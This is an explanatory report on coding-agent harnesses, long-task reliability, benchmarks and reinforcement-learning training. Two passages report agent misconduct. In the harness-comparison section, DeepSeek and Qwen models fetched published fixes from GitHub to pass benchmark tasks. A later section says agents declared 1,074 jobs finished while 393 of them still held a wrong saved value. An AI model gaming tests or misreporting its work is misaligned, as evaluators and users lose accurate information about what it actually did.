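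StateHarness also took more time and used more tokens. On RefactorBench, the average run rose from 383 to 529 seconds and from 25,600 to 33,100 recorded tokens, which exclude some of the extra diagnostic sessions. On ChainSWE, recorded tokens rose by 42 percent. StateHarness still used far fewer tokens there than LongHorizon-Harness, a rival system with separate manager, worker and auditor roles, which used 208,000 per run and fixed only 32.5 percent of the bugs.

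Because StateHarness adds searches, reminders and diagnosis as well as notes, the comparison can't show how much the notes contributed. Notes also include only what the agent thought to write, and they can become outdated as the code changes. An agent may also record a problem and then ignore it. In one run, the agent stopped after noting that its compression program had missed two targets and that further adjustment might help.

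### Sub-agents

A sub-agent has its own context window, so it can do a lot of reading for the main agent. In Task B, a sub-agent could read all the e-mail code and return half a page on where that code uses times. This would keep the main agent's window nearly empty, but the main agent would have only that half page to work from. The sub-agent also has no information about the task beyond its instructions, so if they leave out the midnight rule, it has no reason to look for it.

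In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 354 tasks, using agents and models they selected in July 2026. They ran each task once with parallel sub-agents available and once without, at a total cost of $20,780. The tasks included 100 short ones from SWE-bench Verified and 28 much longer ones from LoopsBench, in which a project develops through a series of dependent changes. LoopsBench resembles Task B most closely. In the table, the first figure is for the agent working alone and the second is for the agent with sub-agents available.

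| Agent and model | SWE-bench Verified, solved | LoopsBench, solved | LoopsBench, tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 71% → 71% | 21% → 25% | 11.5m → 51.7m |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 83% → 59% | 7% → 21% | 15.5m → 21.7m |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 77% → 59% | 25% → 25% | 11.3m → 41.5m |

Sub-agents made two of the three agents much worse at short tasks. They may have helped on LoopsBench, but with them Codex completed only one more task and Claude Code four more. The share of individual tests passed also rose for all three agents, by 2.9 to 6.0 points, which makes some benefit more likely.

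Across all the tasks, the agents used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without them. Although sub-agents work in parallel, average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Among cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, using them cut the time by at least a fifth in only one in eight.

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available and found coordination failures in 650 of them. Lost or missing context accounted for 9 percent of the failures. Agents more often overwrote one another's files or ran out of time before combining their work.

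In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17 minutes, it assigned the program's commands to 20 sub-agents and waited for all to finish, as if each had two hours. Time ran out with 18 still working, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. A longer limit would have avoided this failure, so some of the losses depend on the time the researchers allowed.

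Delegating to sub-agents can work well when the pieces are independent. On another task, eight Kimi Code sub-agents prepared supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm. They finished in 468 seconds instead of 734, and both versions passed every test. Task B is harder to divide because the e-mails, billing and export all depend on how the service stores times. An agent would do better to decide that before delegating. Sub-agents can also check the main agent's work, and Li and colleagues found cases where such checks corrected a mistake in time.

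### Editor tools and written plans

Coding products differ in the tools they give the model. Some offer separate tools for searching, reading and editing. Others provide only a command line, which the model can use for all three if it knows the commands.

IDE-Bench tests models on 80 tasks in eight unpublished codebases, so the tasks can't have appeared in any model's training data. Each model gets 17 tools modelled on those in editors such as Cursor and makes five attempts at each task. In January 2026, GPT 5.2 solved 85 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 95 percent in at least one of the five. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 87.5 and 88.75 percent. Token use varied more than success among the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 used 1.35 million tokens per successful run and GPT 5.1 Codex Max only 282,000, though they solved nearly the same share of tasks within five attempts.

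These scores compare models that all had the same tools, so they can't show whether editor tools help. Fan and colleagues tested this by removing everything except the command line and a few tools for planning and memory.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: editor tools → command line | Terminal-Bench 2.1: editor tools → command line |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
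| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling editor tools that no longer existed, which ended two-thirds of its Terminal-Bench runs. The largest Nemotron model combined several operations into one command. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved slightly more tasks, and its cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, since Mistral's model needed the editor tools to fix bugs in existing code but not for command-line work.

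The choice of tools may make little difference to stronger models. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one. Removing the command line instead had just as little effect.

Fan and colleagues also tested a written plan that the model updates and sees at every step. The plan raised the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. For the two strongest models, it cut costs by about 30 percent and changed the scores by two points or less. Most of the saving came from running fewer checks after editing. The extra checks had gained little on these tasks, but in Task B the agent discovers the billing error through a check after editing.

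### The same model in different harnesses

Companies advertise their harnesses by claiming higher scores, and some published differences between harnesses are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

Liu and Han asked how much of such a difference would appear from running the same harness twice. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. This table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified were solved by each of five of the models. Each task should take a person more than an hour. Where a cell has several numbers, each comes from a separate run.

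| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No harness was best for every model. Changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26 percent. On the easier SWE-bench tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 95.1 percent in Claude Code and just over 93 percent in each of the other harnesses, a difference that could be due to chance.

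Changing the harness usually moves a capable model's score by less than about five points, as long as the harness works properly with the model, but there are exceptions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the easier tasks, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a long reply gets cut off. Developers also train models inside particular harnesses, which could produce more exceptions.

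The larger differences in earlier reports may come partly from how researchers set up the tests. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a single harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. Internet access is another problem. In Liu and Han's own early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access. A harness that allows such downloads could score much higher without helping the model program.

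*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with three open-weight models, three harnesses and 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7 percent, and the task 32 percent. The model's share would presumably have been larger if the comparison had included a much stronger or weaker model.

Harnesses differ more in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode and solved 41 tasks in 90 attempts, while OpenCode solved 36. With Opus 5.5, a task cost $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other two harnesses.

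A harness with short instructions isn't always the cheaper one, because the history is sent again at every step. If the instructions take p tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history, then n steps require a total input of

n·p + a·n(n − 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took an average of 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent took 141. If each step added 1,000 tokens and nothing shortened the history, Claude Code would read 7.1 million tokens and mini-SWE-agent 10 million, even counting Claude Code's much longer instructions. Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent did use the most tokens with this model. Providers charge less for text they have just processed, which reduces the effect on the bill.

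Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Scores for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode's reported token use per solved task was about 40 times Goose's. Goose's reported total works out at roughly 750 tokens per step with one of the models, which is less than mini-SWE-agent's instructions alone. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out much of the text it sends, and the 40-fold difference may be overstated.

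## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Task B could easily take an agent a hundred steps, and one wrong step, such as leaving billing on local time, can make the task fail. In the simplest estimate, each step succeeds independently with the same probability p and the agent never repairs an error, so it completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
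|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

On a benchmark of single steps, a model that scores 99 percent looks about as good as one that scores 99.9 percent. On jobs of 100 steps, the first model finishes 37 percent and the second 90 percent.

The last column comes from solving pⁿ = s for n, which gives n = ln s / ln p, with s set to one half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks make progress look slower than it is. When per-step accuracy is already close to 100%, raising it by less than one percentage point can let a model finish jobs ten times as long.

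### A constant risk of failure

Instead of counting steps, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a skilled person would need. Ord reanalysed data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. If T₅₀ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, then

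success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks should complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), and the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

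The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than predicted. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord thought this ratio was close enough to the predicted one third, given the noise.

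In February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The new analysis used a slightly more general curve, the Weibull:

success = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale. If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so human success falls more slowly on very long tasks.

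The choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is nearly nine minutes with a constant risk, but about half a minute with a Weibull curve where k = 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

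It's also doubtful that the risk of failure falls while an agent works. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves can't show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a 5 percent risk per hour on the rest. It completes 72.5 percent of one-hour tasks and 58 percent of two-hour tasks. If the overall risk were constant, it would complete only 53 percent of the two-hour tasks. The risk seems to decline, although it is constant within every task, because the agent fails more of the hard tasks in the first hour and most of the attempts that continue are on easy ones.

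Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the risk of failure declines within a task, and some evidence that it rises for the strongest models. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task.

Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, and it didn't hold. Qwen3-8B, a small model with reasoning switched on, got every step of a 24-step problem right in 697 of 800 runs. When those 24 steps began a 48-step problem, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate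 value, its error rate returned to that of a short problem. These experiments used arithmetic rather than programming, but they directly measured p falling as n grew.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative to modelling a task as a chain of steps. It treats a task's duration as a difficulty rating, as if the agent and the task were rated opponents. In the simplest version, the agent succeeds with probability T₅₀/(T₅₀ + t), where t is the task's duration and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon. That makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% one, which matches the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two views have different practical consequences. Splitting up long tasks and checking each part should help if they fail because they have many steps, but much less if they fail because they contain one very hard decision.

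### Repairs and early decisions

Agents fix many of their own mistakes, but the formula pⁿ does not account for this. If a step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent finds and fixes a share r of its errors, the effective success rate per step is 1 − e(1 − r). With a 1 percent error rate, fixing nine in ten errors raises success over 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and fixed none.

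METR's researchers compared failed runs by GPT-4 with runs by a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they have to correct it without an outside check, and sometimes make it worse. In Task B, the agent can check its billing work against the test suite, but it has no outside check for the accountant's monthly report.

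Some errors are also hard to repair by the time they appear. Suppose the agent stores each appointment in universal time and doesn't record the time zone in which the customer booked it. Single appointments display correctly everywhere, and the tests pass. Forty steps later, the agent reaches repeating appointments and can't tell whether a Monday meeting should keep its local time in Berlin or in New York when the clocks change. It now has to change the database, the time conversion code and everything it has built on them.

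*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices like this, at forks in long tasks. They erred most at the forks whose consequences lay furthest ahead. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest barely helped, changing GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. Both models already reasoned longest at the hardest forks, which suggests that they recognised the difficulty but lacked the deciding evidence, which would only appear later in the work. If so, an agent in Task B would do better to try out one repeating appointment before converting the database than to think harder about the choice.

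### Models misled by their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can carry out a plan when it is given both the plan and the information it needs. They gave it a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, found its number in the list and added that number to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so a constant error rate couldn't explain the decline.

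The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made. They call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a given text, so wrong sums in that text make another wrong sum more likely. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 handled a long history of correct answers almost perfectly, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

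The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

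Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their main measure also counts a run as failed after one mistake, even if the model later corrects it.

Later models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional worlds in which one event sets off the next. In one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, scored roughly a fifth as high on tasks with 13 stages as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score declined least when it ran in Codex.

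Follow-up experiments have tested ways to stop an error from spreading. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a series of records with reasoning off and numbered each one. Serval then changed one number in the model's history by ten, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct number came before each new record, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

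Cleaning the history removes a mistake in a running total because the mistake exists only in the text, but a coding agent's mistake is also in the files. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan, and edited the agent's history without changing the saved value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and they measured how many of the next few entries the new model got right.

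| What the new model saw | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| A history rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| The original history plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original history plus a note giving the error and the right value | 66% |

The rewritten history and the useful note contained the same correct value, but only the note showed that the work still needed doing. This matters when harnesses shorten an agent's history. If a summary in Task B lists the reminder e-mails as converted when they aren't, the agent has little reason to look at them again.

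Agents also produce such mismatches on their own. In the runs that supplied these cases, agents declared 1,074 jobs finished. In 393 of those jobs, a wrong value was in place and the system had confirmed saving it. The confirmation showed only that the save had worked.

### What a long task adds to its parts

An agent can fail at a long job more often than at its parts without having a special weakness on long jobs. If it completes each of n parts independently with probability p, it completes the whole job with probability pⁿ, which falls as n grows. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of the decline pⁿ doesn't explain.

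Their method divides a job into stages that tests can check separately. For each stage i, the researchers start the agent from a prepared version of the project in which the earlier stages are complete, and measure its success rate qᵢ. Multiplying these rates gives the success to expect on the whole job. The same agent, with the same harness and tools, then does the job from start to finish. The "horizon residual" compares the two:

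Γ = ln(expected success / observed success)

For example, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80 percent of the time should complete all four 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. A residual of zero would mean that the success rates on single repairs fully predict the success rate on the full job. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better on the full job than those rates predict, perhaps because it can go back and fix earlier work.

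The 10 percent in this example is invented. *Benchmarking the Residual* is a position paper and does not measure a residual. Peng and colleagues found no earlier study that carried out the full procedure.

The closest evidence they cite comes from ChainSWE, the series of related bugs that Zou and colleagues used to test StateHarness. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each one started from correctly repaired code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same agents could fix from the correct code. On another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored around 80 percent or more when each milestone started from a prepared codebase, but at best 38 percent when they continued from their own work. Nobody has multiplied the separate scores along each chain of milestones, so those figures don't give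 a residual either. Still, ChainSWE compares the same bugs with and without the agent's own earlier changes, so its 22-point gap is good evidence that inherited mistakes make later fixes fail more often.

The method would be hard to apply to Task B. If one stage is called "convert the reminder e-mails", the agent no longer has to discover that the e-mails need converting, and discovering that is a large part of the job. The prepared code may also store times differently from the agent's own valid design, so the stages wouldn't fit together. Separate stages may also give the agent more total time and tokens. Different ways of dividing the job could produce residuals with opposite signs, in which case Peng and colleagues would draw no firm conclusion. Even a stable positive residual wouldn't show whether the cause was a cluttered history, damaged code or poor planning. To find out, researchers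 would have to change one of these at a time, for instance by clearing the history and leaving the code as it is.

### Extending the same code again and again

Most software changes many times after its first version. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such changes, using 36 problems of three to eight rounds each. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. In later rounds, it has to add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. The agent builds on its own earlier code but starts each round without the previous conversation. It never sees the tests or their results.

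None of the 15 models completed any problem from start to finish. The newest were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results predate the leading models of December 2026. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8 percent of the 196 rounds. It passed all the tests of the new requirements in 28.1 percent of rounds, but in nearly half of those the code failed a test from an earlier round. Across all models, the share of rounds that passed the tests of the main requirements fell from 64.6 percent at the start to 35.5 percent at the end, while the cost per round more than doubled.

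Orlanski and colleagues also measured how tangled the code became. They gave each function a weight based on its number of possible paths, known as its cyclomatic complexity, and its length:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

"Erosion" is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 20, which weighs 200, and ten 25-line functions with complexity 4, which weigh 20 each. Half the weight is in the complicated function, so erosion is 0.5. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded.

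| | Agents | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one case, Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function until it grew from 38 lines to 240. The agents' code also degraded several times faster per round than the human code did per sampled change. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a round adds a whole feature and a human change may be tiny.

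An experiment with prompts gives little support for the idea that tangled code caused the failed tests. When the instructions warned against bloated code, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its share of fully correct rounds also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from round to round. Eight rounds may be too few for untidy code to cause much trouble, whereas a company would have to work with Task B's code for years.

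*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for much longer. The agent builds a small web service that stores and returns data, then receives up to 100 change requests, each combining five changes. The code can reach 6,000 lines. A run ends at the first request the agent can't complete, so the score is the number of turns it completes, including the first build.

Without test results, even the best combination, GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent, averaged only 6.2 turns. The next table shows two models in OpenCode with different amounts of feedback.

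| Feedback after a failed test | GLM-5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no second attempt | 4.5 turns | 1.1 turns |
| Only that the tests failed, with two retries | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Specific error messages, with two retries | 57.0 | 39.4 |

Most of the gain came from the information in the error messages rather than from the extra attempts. If every turn were equally likely to fail, GLM-5's averages would imply a failure rate of about 18 percent per turn without feedback and just over 1 percent with specific messages. Feedback would then have repaired more than nine in ten failures, much as in the repair formula. Stronger models benefited from additional attempts up to about five, but gained little after that.

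Many first failures were small departures from the instructions, such as accepting an empty value in a field that didn't allow one. Agents could reread the instructions in a file at any time, but Sobal and colleagues think they paid less attention to them as the history grew. With up to ten retries, agents fixed most of these bugs, and problems with the tools became more common. Some agents accidentally shut down their own harness when they tried to restart the web service. The harness also affected how much feedback helped. With specific messages and two retries, GLM-5 managed only 15.1 turns in mini-SWE-agent.

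StaminaBench covers one type of program and only open-weight models. Sobal and colleagues estimated that one set of runs with GPT-5.5 would cost about $22,700. The feedback in StaminaBench is also unusually good, because the benchmark supplies new tests with every requested change. In Task B, the agent would have to write its own tests for time zones.

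## How models are trained for long coding tasks

Developers also use tests like StaminaBench's to train the model itself. Models first learn from public code, but it mostly shows finished programs, without the searches, failed tests and corrections behind them. Two later training stages help fill this gap. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded trajectories. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes this order as standard in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

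### A training task

Reinforcement learning needs an environment in which the model can act and software can check the result. *One to More, More to One* (2026) defines a coding environment as five parts: a repository, the version of it that has the problem, a written description of the problem, a reproducible system for running the code, and a verifier.

Suppose the booking service from Task B once sent its reminder e-mails a day late, and a programmer fixed the fault. A training task can start from the code just before the fix. The agent gets the complaint about the late e-mails but not the programmer's solution. The verifier then runs both the tests that failed before the fix and the tests that already passed. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

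*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a cycle. The current model attempts many tasks, each in its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. The training software scores the attempts, adjusts the model's parameters, and starts again with the updated model.

### Eight attempts, two passes

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the task may have been easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, therefore has the model attempt each task several times and compares the results. In the notation of *State2State* (2026), attempt i with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

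Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes what the model wrote in the two passing attempts more likely and what it wrote in the other six less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

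| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect on training. When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much correct work the attempts contained. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

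If a model passes a task with probability p, a group of eight attempts will include both passes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a robotics paper, uses this expression to calculate how many attempts the trainer needs to get one such useful group. The number is about 8 when p is 50 percent, 14 when it is 10 percent and 104 when it is 1 percent. Groups of 16 would not help with the hardest tasks, since the number at 1 percent would be 108. Trainers commonly discard the uninformative groups, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that they do so after the attempts have finished and the computing time has been used.

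Long tasks easily fall into this range. In the simple model pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each step right and n is the number of steps, an agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right completes only about 1 percent of 458-step tasks.

### One reward for hundreds of actions

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes how GRPO gives every token in an attempt, including the tool calls, the same advantage. Suppose an agent attempting Task B finds the hidden link to billing at step 9 but converts the old appointments wrongly at step 150. The attempt fails, so training discourages the discovery at step 9 as much as the mistake. If another attempt passes despite 40 pointless searches, training encourages the searches too. The effect of training on useless steps should average out over enough attempts, because such steps occur in failures as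 well as successes, but each attempt at a long task takes a lot of compute.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks at every training step, or about 25,000 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and raised its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6 percent. Running the attempts took 43.8 percent of the money, updating the model took 43.5 percent, and grading took the rest.

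One unit of DeepSeek's system starts about 3 million sandboxes a day, and a single job can request 32,000 at once. Containers are the most common type of sandbox for software tasks. Huang and colleagues found that the median container lasted 17 minutes, while the longest-lived 1 percent lasted over three hours. GRPO can't compute an advantage until every attempt in the group has finished, so a few slow attempts can hold up the rest. Xiaomi's trainer pauses unfinished attempts and resumes them in the next round. The updated model then has to reprocess the history of each paused attempt before continuing it.

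### Credit for partial progress

The verifier contains more information than its final verdict. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use its individual tests to reward progress during an attempt. After each edit, they compute

progress = p − 0.1 (if any test has broken) − 0.5b

where p is the share of the target tests that now pass and b is the share of previously working tests that now fail. An edit that fixes two of four target tests but breaks 10 of 200 others moves the score from 0 to 0.375. Repairing those ten later adds 0.125. Each action gets credit for the change it causes, and earlier actions get a smaller share. An agent can't collect extra credit by breaking something and mending it again, because the loss and the gain cancel.

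The agent doesn't see these test results. A second sandbox repeats the agent's edits and runs the tests while the agent writes its next step, which added only two seconds to the average attempt. Agents also earn a little credit for finding relevant files, which are identified from the original solution or from notes made when the dataset was built.

On SWE-bench Pro, the base model solved 30.8 percent of tasks, compared with 33.9 percent after ordinary GRPO training and 39.3 percent after training with Cui and colleagues' method. Without partial rewards, their method reached 34.7 percent, so these rewards account for most of its improvement over GRPO. The partial rewards also reduced the number of turns per attempt from about 116 to 78. Giving them too much weight lowered the scores, perhaps because it discouraged the agent from exploring.

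### Restarting from the middle

An agent that fails at step 150 may have done the first 149 steps well. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the sandbox's disk and the agent's history after every turn, so a new attempt can start from any of them. When attempts fail, the same model reads the verifier's report, picks a turn to go back to and writes a different next action. In Task B, the model could go back to just before the conversion and keep what it had learned about billing.

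Each training group of eight consists of two fresh attempts and three branches from each. The trainer removes the failure analysis from the text the model learns from, so the model must learn to choose the better action without it. The team used two methods to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on tasks from real projects.

| | SWE-bench Pro V2, hard tasks | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hours per training step |
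|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 |

Ordinary GRPO improved the model on one benchmark and made it worse on the other two, so success on the training tasks doesn't guarantee better performance elsewhere. SPROUT's gain on DeepSWE was modest, at about four more of the 113 tasks than the untrained model solved.

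Restarting helps mainly because the verifier's report shows what to change. In a separate experiment without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5 percent of DeepSWE tasks in one attempt and 85.8 percent with SPROUT. It solved 49.6 percent with restarts but no suggested next action, and 53.1 percent when the reviewer knew only that the attempt had failed. These figures don't measure what an agent could do alone, because real work rarely comes with hidden tests that show why each attempt failed.

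### Imitating selected attempts

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the all-fail problem by training a smaller model on the successes of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher attempts each task several times, software selects the good trajectories, and the smaller model learns to reproduce the teacher's messages and tool calls. It can learn from every selected trajectory, even one it could never have produced itself.

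The rule for choosing which attempts to train on matters for long tasks, because perfect attempts are rare and come mostly from the easier tasks. *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts an attempt at its easiest tasks only if it passes at least 90 percent of the tests, but lowers the threshold to 60 percent for the hardest. The resulting model scored 27.1 percent on NL2Repo-Bench, a set of 104 tasks that each require a complete software project. The score was 25.0 percent when the threshold was 95 percent for every task, and 26.4 percent when it was 60 percent for every task. The differences are small, but they suggest that dropping the hard tasks hurts performance more than including some flawed attempts.

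### Turning public projects into environments

A real bug fix comes with much of what a training environment needs, including the code before and after, a description of the problem and often a test. Developers can collect such fixes from GitHub automatically. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi ran the tests before and after applying each known fix, and repeated this eight times to exclude tests with unstable results. When the original description was missing or too vague, a language model wrote a new one.

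Most such fixes are short, so to get longer tasks, Zhao and colleagues took whole projects, removed the code and asked agents to rebuild them from documentation. They chose projects that passed at least 90 percent of their own tests and whose tests ran more than half of the code. Existing documentation was usually too incomplete, so language models wrote new documents in several stages. They divided each project into its main abilities and traced which functions the tests used. For each ability, one agent drafted a chapter, another looked for omissions, and a third filled them in. Scripts then deleted the original code, its tests and any leftover copies.

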